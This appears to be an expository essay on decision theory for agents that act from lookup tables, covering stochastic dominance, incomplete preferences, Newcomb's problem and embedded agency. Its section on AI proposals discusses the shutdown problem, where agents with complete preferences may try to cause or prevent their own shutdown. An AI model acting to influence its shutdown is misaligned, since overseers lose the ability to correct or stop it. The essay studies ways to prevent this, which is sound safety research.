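Bales and colleagues defend this second view. Their principle of *Competitiveness* permits an action if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Both boxes pass this test. The delivery robot's table SSD also passes, even though SDS stochastically dominates it. SSD gives (5, 2) against SDS's (15, 0) at the crates, and (25, 0) against (5, 1) at the puddle, so it is not worse in any state.

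Hare argued that the dollar is a reason to take the right box and that there is no reason to take the left. Bales and colleagues respond with a case in which a fire destroys your possessions. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It then adds a dollar to the right box. If the coin landed heads, the charity also puts a suit in each box.

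| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take right | Suit shop voucher, suit, $1 | Casual shop voucher, $1 |
| Take left | Casual shop voucher, suit | Suit shop voucher |

You would most like a suit together with casual clothes, and only the left box can provide both. But if you count the contents separately, the boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, and the right box also offers a dollar. Counting them separately is a mistake because their value depends on the combination. This refutes Hare's argument in its simple form, but it doesn't affect stochastic dominance, which compares complete outcomes and doesn't favour the right box here.

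Hare also compares the problem with a version that has only one box, where you choose whether to take it with or without an extra dollar. The chances are the same as before, and you should obviously take the dollar. Bales and colleagues point out that this remains obvious if a die replaces the coin, so that the box has a 1/6 chance of containing A and a 5/6 chance of containing B. With two boxes, if the right box has a 1/6 chance of containing A, the left has a 5/6 chance, and prospectism permits taking either. They find this difference between the one-box and two-box cases surprising, but it seems reasonable because the left box now offers a much better chance of A, and somebody who completed their preferences in A's favour could sensibly give up a dollar for that.

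### The case for stochastic dominance

Francis and Gustafsson argue that we shouldn't always defer to what we would think with full information. Suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. If you knew how the coin would land, you would prefer one of the bets to not betting. It doesn't follow that you may bet without knowing, since the terms could be bad enough to make either bet foolish.

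They also show that a stronger state-by-state principle leads to a cycle. This principle says that one gamble is better than another if its outcome is never worse in any state and is better in at least one. Bales and colleagues suggest a similar principle, "Strong Competitiveness", as an explanation of simpler cases. With the robot's outcomes and three equally likely states, Francis and Gustafsson's example becomes:

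| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | (4, 1) | (10, 0) | (5, 1) |
| G₂ | (5, 1) | (4, 1) | (10, 0) |
| G₃ | (10, 0) | (5, 1) | (4, 1) |

G₁ beats G₂ in state 1 and is incomparable with it in the other two states. Likewise, G₂ beats G₃ in state 2, and G₃ beats G₁ in state 3. The principle therefore ranks the gambles in a circle, although all three are the same lottery. Competitiveness itself avoids the cycle because it permits actions without ranking them.

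In their positive argument, Francis and Gustafsson add a third option to Hare's problem, a box that contains the same prize as the right box but no dollar. The right box is better than the third box in either state. If swapping A and B between two equally likely states makes no difference, the third box is exactly as good as the left one. By transitivity, the right box is then better than the left.

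Someone who accepts Competitiveness will deny that the swap is neutral. Francis and Gustafsson defend it with an outcome C that is worse than both A and B in every way, such as eating poison when A is an apple and B an orange. They assume that swapping C with either fruit between equally likely states makes no difference, since nothing incomparable is involved. Three such swaps have the effect of swapping A and B:

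| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | – |
| 2 | C | B | A | Swap A and C |
| 3 | B | C | A | Swap B and C |
| 4 | B | A | C | Swap A and C |

Each gamble is as good as the one before, so gamble 4 is as good as gamble 1. Both give C in state 3, and the *sure-thing principle* lets us ignore a state in which two gambles have the same outcome. That leaves an even chance of A or B in each gamble, with the states swapped. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must give up transitivity, the sure-thing principle or the use of probabilities even among comparable outcomes.

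The argument is persuasive, though a person making a single choice between two boxes could dispute the sure-thing principle. The robot's owner has a further reason to follow stochastic dominance, because the robot uses its table many times. Over 300 trips, with each percept occurring 100 times, SSD causes 3,000 minutes of delay and 200 breakages, while SDS causes 2,000 minutes and 100 breakages. If the owner also applies the rule to totals, SDS is better, even though SSD was worse on no single trip.

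### Too many options left

The opposite complaint about incomplete rankings is that they permit too many options. The number permitted tends to grow with the number of considerations the ranking keeps separate. Suppose 1,000 options have independent random scores on each consideration, and one option beats another only if it scores at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. On average, about 7 options are unbeaten with two considerations, 29 with three and 157 with five.

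Uncertain beliefs make the problem worse. An agent that uses a set of probability distributions can rule out an option only if some alternative is better under all of them. People who want to count the effects of their actions on everybody, including distant generations, have little evidence about most of those effects. They may therefore be able to rule out almost none of their options, a condition philosophers call *cluelessness*.

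In 2025, Kollin and colleagues proposed a response called *bracketing*. The agent looks for the largest groups of affected people for whom the effect is clearly good or clearly bad under every distribution, and sets everybody else aside. Suppose a donor considers two distributions possible. A donation benefits people nearby by 10 units under both, but its effect on future people is +100 under one and −100 under the other. The total is +110 or −90, so it doesn't determine whether the donor should give. Setting the future people aside leaves +10, so the donor should give.

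One criticism is that the verdict depends on how the agent divides up the people affected. Suppose the donor splits the future people into two groups:

| Group | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby people | +10 | +10 |
| Future group 1 | −30 | −30 |
| Future group 2 | +130 | −70 |

The future total is still +100 or −100. But the largest set of groups with a clear result now consists of the nearby people and future group 1, whose combined total is −20. The donor should therefore not give, although neither the facts nor the donor's beliefs have changed. Defenders of bracketing need a reason to prefer one division, such as one that treats each person separately.

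Anthony DiGiovanni found that some forms of bracketing also violate the sure-thing principle. For example, suppose an action costs nearby people 5 units, and its effect on future people depends on a question whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Each cell gives the effect under the two distributions:

| | Before learning the answer | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby people | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | −5, −5 |
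| Future people | +9, +9 | +21, −3 | −3, +21 |
| Everyone | +4, +4 | +16, −8 | −8, +16 |

Before learning the answer, the agent can take everyone into account and should act. Whichever answer it learns, the effect on future people is then unclear, so the agent sets them aside and should not act. Such an agent might pay to avoid learning the answer. Kollin and colleagues suggest that agents can avoid losses over time by choosing complete plans, as the robot's designer does.

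A related proposal, *lexical filtering*, lets a less important value decide whenever a more important one leaves a comparison open. This can produce a cycle. Suppose the robot's owner uses battery consumption to settle comparisons that minutes and breakages leave open, and (5, 1) uses the least power, (10, 0) more and (4, 1) the most. Then (5, 1) beats (10, 0) and (10, 0) beats (4, 1), both on battery use, while (4, 1) beats (5, 1) on lateness. The battery rule therefore requires the robot to make a losing series of swaps that it was previously only permitted to make. Choosing among complete plans would again prevent this.

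Other participants question whether an agent should accept every option that survives pairwise comparison. Levi's rule, described earlier, is stricter, but it could still leave many options if the distributions differ widely.

A ranking can be correct and still leave many options undominated, because the agent's values and evidence may not settle which is best. The designer still needs a tie-breaker, and the battery and closed-road examples suggest applying it to whole tables instead of one comparison at a time.

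### Proposals for AI systems

Some researchers want to use gaps in preferences to make AI systems safer. The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that does useful work without causing or preventing the press of its shutdown button. If the agent's preferences are complete, it will usually prefer either a longer or a shorter life. Even if it is indifferent between two lives of different lengths, a small improvement to one makes it prefer that one, and it may then try to influence when it shuts down.

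Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between *trajectories* of the same length. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. An agent that wants to make paperclips would prefer more paperclips to fewer in lives of equal length, but would have no preference between a short life and a long one, however many paperclips each contained. Resisting shutdown normally takes some effort or resources, so the agent would have no reason to resist. Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, the agent maximizes expected utility as if it could not affect its chances of being shut down at each moment.

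Thornley defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random. A deterministic table can't represent a lack of preference in this sense, so some rows must contain probabilities. To produce the randomness, the training method gives an agent less reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, and prevents it from remembering its earlier choices. The method worked when Thornley and his co-authors tested it on simple agents that learn from rewards, which is encouraging but is only weak evidence about more capable systems.

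The dispute about whether agents tend to complete their preferences matters for this proposal, because agents that filled the gaps in their preferences could come to care about when they shut down. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that this could happen unless someone finds a way around their argument. Thornley replies that agents can resist money pumps by sticking to plans, so they don't need to fill the gaps. An agent that picks at random should then pick among whole plans, because one that tosses a coin at every step is the easiest to exploit.

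In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) focus more on gaps in people's preferences. They study the *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to help a person and has to learn the person's utility function from their choices. The robot can act, defer to the person or do nothing. They prove that the robot will always be willing to defer to a fully rational person. If the person makes mistakes, the robot will stay under human supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what the person wants.

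People who rate language models' answers usually have to pick one of two, and someone who finds the answers incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues show that this person will look irrational to the robot, which can weaken the robot's reason to defer. Suppose the delivery robot's owner chooses between (5, 1) and (10, 0), and later between (4, 1) and (10, 0), and picks each option about half the time. A robot that treats even odds as equal value will conclude that (4, 1) and (5, 1) are equally good, yet the owner always picks (4, 1) over (5, 1). Letting people report that they can't compare two options would avoid this confusion.

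For the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues give the instruction to shut down absolute priority over the robot's other tasks instead of relying on gaps. No amount of success at a task can then justify ignoring the instruction. These preferences violate continuity, like those of the earlier owner who considered any risk of injury unacceptable. They could have the same drawback if nearly every action slightly changes the probability that the robot will obey the instruction.

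## When the percept does not settle the right action

In the delivery robot's corridor, the percept and the action together determine the outcome, and nothing reacts to what the robot's table prescribes for other percepts. Either assumption can fail, because two situations may produce the same percept but need different actions, and people may predict what the robot would do and act on their prediction.

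### Two cells that look alike

Suppose the robot's charging point is in the middle cell of a dark passage three cells long. At the end of the day the robot is equally likely to be in the left cell or the right cell, and its camera returns "dark" in both. It can move left or right, and if it drives into an end wall it stays where it is. It should move right if it is in the left cell and left if it is in the right cell.

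A deterministic table over single percepts has only one entry for "dark". If the entry is "right", the robot reaches the charger in one step from the left cell and never reaches it from the right cell. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every step has a one-in-two chance of reaching the charger on each step, so it takes two steps on average. A robot with one bit of memory can try right first and then left, which takes at most two steps.

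| Robot | Charging within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin at every step | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Tries right, then left | 50% | 100% | 100% |

If the owner wants the robot to arrive sooner, the coin-tossing robot stochastically dominates the one that always moves right, and the robot with a memory dominates both. The owner doesn't need a utility function to see this. Tossing the coin only once, before setting out, would not help, because the robot would still be stuck half the time.

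The case for the coin depends on the probabilities. If the robot is in the left cell 80% of the time, always moving right gives it an 80% chance of charging within one step. Every coin-tossing table gives it a lower chance, so none dominates. A table with one bit of memory still dominates, because the robot can try right first and keep the 80% chance. The earlier theorem on limited memory shows why some such aid is necessary, since no single action is optimal in both of the situations that the robot can't tell apart.

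### What memoryless policies can lose

A *memoryless policy* chooses an action, or a probability for each action, from the current percept alone. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, study how much an agent can lose by using one. Their main example has two states that produce the same percept, and two actions, A and B. In one state, B earns a payoff of R and moves the agent to the other state, while A loses R and leaves the agent in place. In the other state, the actions swap roles.

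An agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once and then loses R forever. Suppose R is 1 and each payoff counts for 90% as much as the one before. The totals are then:

| Policy | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and takes the right action | 10 |
| Alternates between A and B | 8 or 10, depending on the starting state |
| Tosses a fair coin at every step | 0 on average |
| Always takes the same action | −8 at best |

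The example shows that an agent can lose a lot of reward by confusing just two states. It also shows that a memoryless policy that randomizes can do much better than any deterministic one, though even the best randomizing policy can do much worse than an agent that sees the state. Finally, a policy that changes over time can do better than any that doesn't. Alternating between actions requires some memory, because the agent has to know whether the current step is odd or even.

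Singh and colleagues call the losses "arbitrarily" large because R can be any size. This is less significant than it sounds, since a utility scale has no natural unit. It is more informative to compare each policy's total with the range of possible totals, which in the example runs from −10 to 10. The best deterministic policy gets a tenth of the way from the worst total to the best, and the coin gets halfway. If each payoff counted for 99% as much as the one before it, the deterministic policy would get only a hundredth of the way.

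Singh and colleagues also show that sometimes no memoryless policy is best for every percept. Suppose that percept X always leads to one of two look-alike states and percept Y to the other. In the first state, action A earns 100 and B loses 100. In the second, the payoffs are reversed. Making A more likely helps an agent that has just seen X and hurts one that has just seen Y. They therefore recommend judging a policy by its average payoff per step, which weights the two cases by how often each arises. If the cases are compared separately instead, no policy in this example dominates any other.

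How much randomness a memoryless policy needs depends on how badly its percepts confuse different states. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) gives an upper bound that holds for any rewards. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, according to *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021), so no known method is fast on all large cases. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that can't see the whole state.) The practical evidence for randomizing is mixed. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) lists several studies in which randomizing policies beat deterministic ones, but also cites experiments by Cohen and Parmentier that cast doubt on how general the advantage is.

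### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must leave the motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

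The driver has one percept, "intersection", so his table has one row. If the entry is "exit", he always ends up in the disastrous area, and if it is "continue", he always ends up at the motel, so no deterministic table gets him home. If he instead continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His average payoff is then 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p², which is highest when p is 2/3.

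| Plan | Disaster (0) | Motel (1) | Home (4) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Continue with probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 4/3 |

Preferring to arrive sooner was enough to justify the coin in the dark passage, but ranking home above the motel and the motel above the disaster is not enough to justify it here. Continuing with probability 2/3 gives the driver a 2/9 chance of getting home and a 1/3 chance of disaster. If he always continues, he has no chance of either, so neither lottery stochastically dominates the other.

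The ranking does rule out some plans. If p is below 1/2, replacing it with 1 − p leaves the chance of getting home unchanged and makes the disaster less likely, so the driver should never exit more than half the time. From 1/2 upwards, raising p makes both the disaster and getting home less likely, so all these plans are undominated. To choose between them, the driver needs to know how good the motel is compared with the other two outcomes. If the motel were worth 2 instead of 1, he should always continue, although the order of the outcomes would be the same.

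Randomizing helps here because one trip can use the same row twice. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Isbell showed in 1957 that randomizing can help an agent that maximizes expected utility only if a run can use a row more than once. If a run uses a row at most once, the average payoff is a weighted sum of the probabilities in that row, and the agent does at least as well by always taking the action with the largest weight. The driver's chance of getting home, p(1 − p), contains the same probability twice and is zero if he always continues or always exits. Singh and colleagues' agent also meets the same percept repeatedly. If an agent remembers everything, its table has a row for each history and it never uses the same row twice, so it loses nothing by being deterministic, as *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) notes. If the driver could remember whether he had already passed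 an intersection, he would continue at the first, exit at the second and get home every time.

### Changing the plan at the intersection

Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox because the driver may want to abandon his plan on the way, though his preferences haven't changed and he has learned nothing he didn't expect. Suppose he planned to continue at every intersection. When he reaches one, he considers it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting is then worth 2 on average, more than the motel.

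The same thing happens with the randomizing plan. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three fifths of the intersections he reaches are first ones. If he assigns a probability of 3/5 to being at the first, and assumes that any new plan will also apply at the next intersection, he does best by continuing with probability 1/3. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. Its average payoff from the start is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is worse than 4/3.

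Other economists deny that there is a paradox. *The Absent-Minded Driver* argues that the driver's considerations when planning differ from those when acting, but don't conflict with them. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* recommends describing such problems so that no two decisions on the same route count as a single decision. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a similar solution, in which the driver assumes that his choice at this intersection doesn't affect what he would do at the other one. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 there, exiting now gives an average of 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing gives 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5, so he has no reason to change the plan.

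They take no firm view on which way of reasoning is right at the intersection, but they think the proper rule is to stick to the plan that was best at the start. The designer of a decision table can easily follow this rule, because the designer fills in the row before the trip and the robot doesn't reconsider it.

### Newcomb's problem

Isbell interpreted such problems differently. The "driver" could be an organization whose members act at different times but all follow the same simple instructions, so that one row guides several agents. A row can also have an effect through someone who only wants to know what it contains.

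In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, it has left the opaque box empty.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
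| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) models problems like this with finitely many percepts and actions and a deterministic policy from histories to actions. It adds a hidden state that the agent can't observe and that may contain information about the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is the content of the opaque box.

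Suppose the agent chooses an action after it perceives the boxes, treating the content as fixed. Taking both is better in each column of the grid, so it takes both. Now suppose a designer chooses the table before the prediction, and the predictor is perfect. The content of the box then depends on the table's entry, so two of the grid's four cells can't occur. In the remaining two, "one box" leads to $1,000,000 and "both boxes" to $1,000, so the designer enters "one box".

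With a perfect predictor, a designer only needs to prefer more money to less in order to choose "one box". If the predictor is right 99% of the time, "one box" gives a 99% chance of $1,000,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, while "both boxes" gives a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000. The first lottery is much more likely to pay at least $1,000,000, but only the second guarantees at least $1,000, so neither dominates. The average payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000. A designer who maximizes the average chooses "one box" whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

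Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* asks the agent itself to reason roughly as its designer would. The agent is a program S whose memories and sensory data are an input X, and it chooses an output Y by considering what would follow if S returned Y on X. Any other program that runs S on X, such as a predictor that simulates the agent, would also get Y. In a comment below the post, Dai suggests imagining that the creator of S had time to write a "giant lookup table" with the best output for every input. S should return the table's entry for X. This approach came to be called *updateless decision theory*, because the agent chooses without first updating its beliefs on what it perceives. Yudkowsky, in *Updateless decision theories*, notes that choosing with and without updating gives the same policy in normal problems but can give different policies in problems like Newcomb's.

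### The causal reply

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it would cause. In Everitt and colleagues' notation, a causal agent considering action a keeps its prior belief P(s) about the hidden state s. *Evidential decision theory* uses P(s | a) instead, treating the action as evidence about the state. An evidential agent takes one box because doing so is good evidence that the box is full.

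A causal theorist replies that the predictor has already made its prediction, so the agent can't change what is in the box. Whatever is there, taking both boxes gives the agent $1,000 more. On this view, people who take one box leave richer because that box was full, and they would have left even richer with both. Everitt and colleagues report a 2009 survey of 931 respondents in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

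The causal theorist can agree with the designer about what to install before the prediction. Everitt and colleagues show this by offering the agent a $300,000 contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If the offer comes before the prediction, a causal agent signs. The fine makes taking one box the better action, the predictor foresees this, and the agent leaves with $700,000 instead of $1,000. If the offer comes after the prediction, the agent refuses. The theorist and the designer therefore disagree about what to do after the prediction, and the designer's argument doesn't settle that.

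Choosing a whole table does not by itself change a causal agent's answer. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent makes the same predictions about its next percept whether it considers only its next action or its whole future policy. Neither choice affects its beliefs about what has already happened. The answer changes only if the hidden state can depend on the table. To allow this, the designer can choose the table before the predictor examines it, or follow Dai and treat the agent's action and the predictor's simulation as outputs of the same program. If the predictor had studied the designer last week and predicted their choice of table, only Dai's method would still favour "one box".

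Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, support Dai's approach with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. A causal agent that thinks its opponent will cooperate with probability q expects 2q from cooperating and 2q + 1 from defecting, so it defects. But the two programs always do the same thing, so both would do better if the program cooperated. The difficulty is saying what would happen if a fixed program returned something it doesn't return. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of this, and Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" for it.

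It also matters why an action and a hidden state are correlated. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes people more likely to stroke cats. An evidential agent refuses to stroke a kitten, because stroking it would be evidence of having the parasite. An evidential agent that conditions on its whole future policy also treats its plan never to stroke a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it sees less reason to visit a doctor who could remove the parasite. In Newcomb's problem the prediction depends on what the designer writes in the table, but whether someone has the parasite does not. A designer can therefore write "take one box" for Newcomb's problem and "stroke" for the kitten without contradiction.

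### Rows that never come into use

In an ordinary environment, an entry for a situation that never arises makes no difference, but it can when a predictor is present. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who can release a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and a wealthy AI system at least $150 million, unless the system pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher can predict the system perfectly and will release the virus only if the system would pay.

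Once the virus is out, paying loses less money than refusing, so an agent that chooses its action after the percept "virus" pays. An agent that compares whole tables chooses "refuse" as the entry for "virus". The researcher releases the virus if the entry is "pay", and the system loses $100 million. If the entry is "refuse", the researcher never releases it, so the system loses nothing and never uses the entry.

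The earlier section's method of working backwards can't find this entry. It assumes that the chance of each percept depends only on the history so far, but here the chance of "virus" depends on what the agent would do after seeing it. A designer who used that method would write "pay". Comparing whole tables avoids the mistake, and since the predictor is perfect, the designer again only needs to prefer losing less money.

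### Counterfactual mugging

In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. With a perfect predictor, the final balances are:

| Entry for "heads" | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
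|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 |

After seeing heads, the agent can keep $100 or have nothing, so anyone who prefers more money will refuse. Before the toss, the same preference doesn't settle the choice, because neither entry dominates the other. Giving has an even chance of leaving the agent with $10,100, which refusing can't match, but refusing guarantees at least $100.

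In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, each table leads to a single certain outcome, so ranking the outcomes is enough. In counterfactual mugging, one table leads to a gamble even with a perfect predictor. To choose between the tables, the agent has to compare the difference between $0 and $100 with the difference between $100 and $10,100. If it maximizes average money, it should enter "give", for an average of $5,050 against $100. If it needs its last $100 for food, it may reasonably enter "refuse". An updateless agent that rejects the gamble does so because of how it values the outcomes of the whole table, which is different from the causal theorist's argument for refusing.

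*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure that requires no extraordinary predictor. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that the card is high. Alice loses $1 if he says 100%, 25 cents if he says 50%, and nothing if he says 0%. Bob can't see her face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

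If Alice has a low card, showing it saves her 25 cents. But if she shows low cards and hides high ones, Bob will recognize a hidden card as high. With that table, she loses nothing half the time and $1 the other half, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, she always loses 25 cents. Again the order of the outcomes doesn't settle the choice, because showing low cards gives her a chance of losing nothing, while hiding every card protects her from losing $1.

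### The boundary between agent and world

Every decision table assumes a boundary between the agent and the world, crossed only by percepts through a known set of inputs and by actions through a known set of outputs. The predictor already weakens this assumption, because it uses information about the agent that didn't come from the agent's actions. *Embedded Agency* argues that the assumption fails for any agent that is part of the world it acts on.

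The essay contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world. Alexei sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy has no such fixed channels. She is made of the same sort of parts as her surroundings, she is smaller than they are, and they may contain copies of her.

A designer may therefore not know all the percepts. Soares and Fallenstein mention an experiment in which a computer searched for a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The search instead turned tracks on the motherboard into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A designer listing the circuit's inputs would probably have left out radio waves.

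The table may also fail to determine the outcome. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that might overheat when an action takes a lot of computation. Two programs could then have the same entry in every row, but one of them could damage the machine while working out what to do. Everitt and colleagues add that the environment could alter the program, so that the agent takes actions it didn't plan. A designer can include heat or damage in the outcomes, but then has to compare programs on particular machines as well as tables.

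An agent that fills in its own table faces a further difficulty, which *Embedded Agency* illustrates with a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. The agent is a program that knows its own code and searches for proofs about what would happen if it took each note. Suppose it takes the $5 if it finds a proof of "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing," and otherwise takes the $10.

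If the statement had a proof, the agent would take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a statement has a proof whenever the agent can prove that having one would make it true. If the agent searches for long enough, it therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

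A designer doesn't have this problem, because they can consider each entry and see that "$10" leads to more money. *Embedded Agency* points out that this outside view already separates the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of what has to be solved. The separation is a reasonable approximation for a delivery robot with a camera and two possible actions, so the robot's owner can safely ignore these puzzles. It is much less reasonable for a program that other programs can read, copy or modify.

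Choosing a whole table in advance also requires foresight. According to *Embedded Agency*, updateless decision theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation, and an agent smaller than its world may later think of possibilities it had never considered. A finite set of percepts solves part of this problem, because a designer can in principle list every input before the agent receives any. But the designer also has to know what each input might mean and where each action could lead, which the list doesn't include.

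## The cost of building and storing the table

A designer who knows what every percept means and where every action leads still has to work out the table's entries and store them. Both jobs are trivial with three percepts and two actions, as in the delivery robot's corridor, but they quickly become impossible as an agent gains sensors and memory.

### How tables grow

An agent with k yes-or-no sensors has 2ᵏ percepts. A table for n percepts and m actions takes about n × log₂ m bits to store. For example, ten sensors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 percepts. With four actions, each entry takes two bits, so one table takes 2,048 bits, or 256 bytes. There are 4¹⁰²⁴ = 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible tables of this kind, a number with 617 digits.

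The table grows much faster when the agent has memory. If the agent's action depends on its last ten percepts, the table needs a row for every sequence of ten, or (2¹⁰)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ rows, which is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At two bits per row, the table would fill more than 300 quadrillion one-terabyte drives.

For a table over whole histories, the number of rows is the earlier sum n + n² + … + nᵀ. Even the delivery robot, with its three percepts, soon outgrows any machine:

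| Trips | Rows |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 88,572 |
| 20 | 5,230,176,600 |
| 40 | About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Russell and Norvig use the same calculation to show that an agent that looks up its actions in a table is doomed to failure. They put the table for chess at 10¹⁵⁰ entries, according to Alex's Notes, a reader's online notes on their textbook, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

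Programs can be much smaller than the tables they reproduce. The robot with one bit of memory needed only six rows for any number of trips. Pollett (2022), in university lecture notes, describes the key challenge of artificial intelligence as getting rational behaviour from a "smallish program" instead of a vast table. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a forum post, argues that with enough entries, a program that stores the table is always longer than one that computes the function, because even the most efficient encoding of the table grows with the number of entries. This is right when a short program for the function exists, but most tables have no such program.

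### Shannon's counting argument

In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that most functions have no small circuit, because there are far more functions than small circuits. The following derivation applies his counting argument to the agent with ten sensors and four actions.

1. Build circuits from gates that take two bits and return one. There are 16 functions a gate can compute.
2. In a circuit with s gates, each input of a gate comes from one of the ten sensors or from another gate, which makes at most s + 10 sources. There are thus at most 16(s + 10)² ways to set up each gate.
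3. Two of the s + 10 sources supply the two bits that encode the action. There are therefore at most (16(s + 10)²)ˢ × (s + 10)² circuits.
4. For s = 100, this is less than 2¹⁷⁷⁰. Each circuit computes at most one table, and there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ tables.

Circuits of up to 100 gates can therefore compute fewer than one in 2²⁷⁸ of the possible tables. The count covers smaller circuits because a designer can always add gates that do nothing. By the same count, almost every table for k sensors and two actions needs more than about 2ᵏ/(2k) gates when k is large. For the 100 bits that make up ten remembered percepts, that is about 6 × 10²⁷ gates.

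Most tables also cannot be compressed much. There are fewer than 2²⁰³⁹ strings of 2,038 bits or less, so no encoding can shorten as many as one in 500 of the 2,048-bit tables by ten bits or more.

The argument doesn't show that any particular table is hard, and most of the tables it counts are useless. Filling in every row by tossing coins would almost certainly produce a typical one. A useful table tends to have regularities because its environment has them. For example, if only three known sensors out of the ten affect what the agent should do, eight rows determine the other 1,016, and there are only 4⁸ = 65,536 such tables.

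A useful table may not have a short description, however. A robot that must enter a different random code at every door needs to store all the codes. A short description may also be too slow to use. A few lines of code could play perfect chess by searching every continuation to the end of the game and picking the best move. Russell and Subramanian note that such a program will choose the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

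### Finding the entries

The 256-byte table fits on any chip, but the designer has to select it from 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible tables. Choosing a good one requires a model of consequences, which gives the outcome of each action in each row, and a way to compare tables.

If each action has a certain outcome, the model must include 1,024 × 4 = 4,096 outcomes. With a fixed priority list, the designer can fill each row with three comparisons, or 3,072 in total. If two undominated actions survive in every row, a designer who doesn't want to commit to a list has to choose among 2¹⁰²⁴ tables, some of which may be dominated, as the robot's table SSD was.

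Even the priority list doesn't help with the table of 2¹⁰⁰ rows, because a computer that filled in a billion rows per second would need about 40 trillion years to finish.

A designer can shorten the search by *satisficing*, a method Russell and Subramanian credit to the economist Herbert Simon. The designer sets a standard in advance and stops at the first candidate that meets it. This requires no utility function, since the standard can be a minimum probability that the outcome falls in a given increasing set. But the first acceptable candidate may be a poor one. A designer who required only a two-in-three chance of breaking nothing might stop at SSD, although SDS also meets that standard and dominates SSD.

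The agent can also work out each entry when it needs it. Over 40 trips, the robot uses just 40 of its 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows, so nobody has to compute the rest. But the world keeps changing while the agent computes. A rough answer now may be better than a perfect one later, and a good agent has to take this into account.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian compare several standards for such an agent. At every moment, a *perfectly rational* agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. This is impossible in most environments because calculation takes time. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started calculating. *Metalevel rationality* requires the agent to choose the best computations before it acts, but choosing them may be harder than the original problem.

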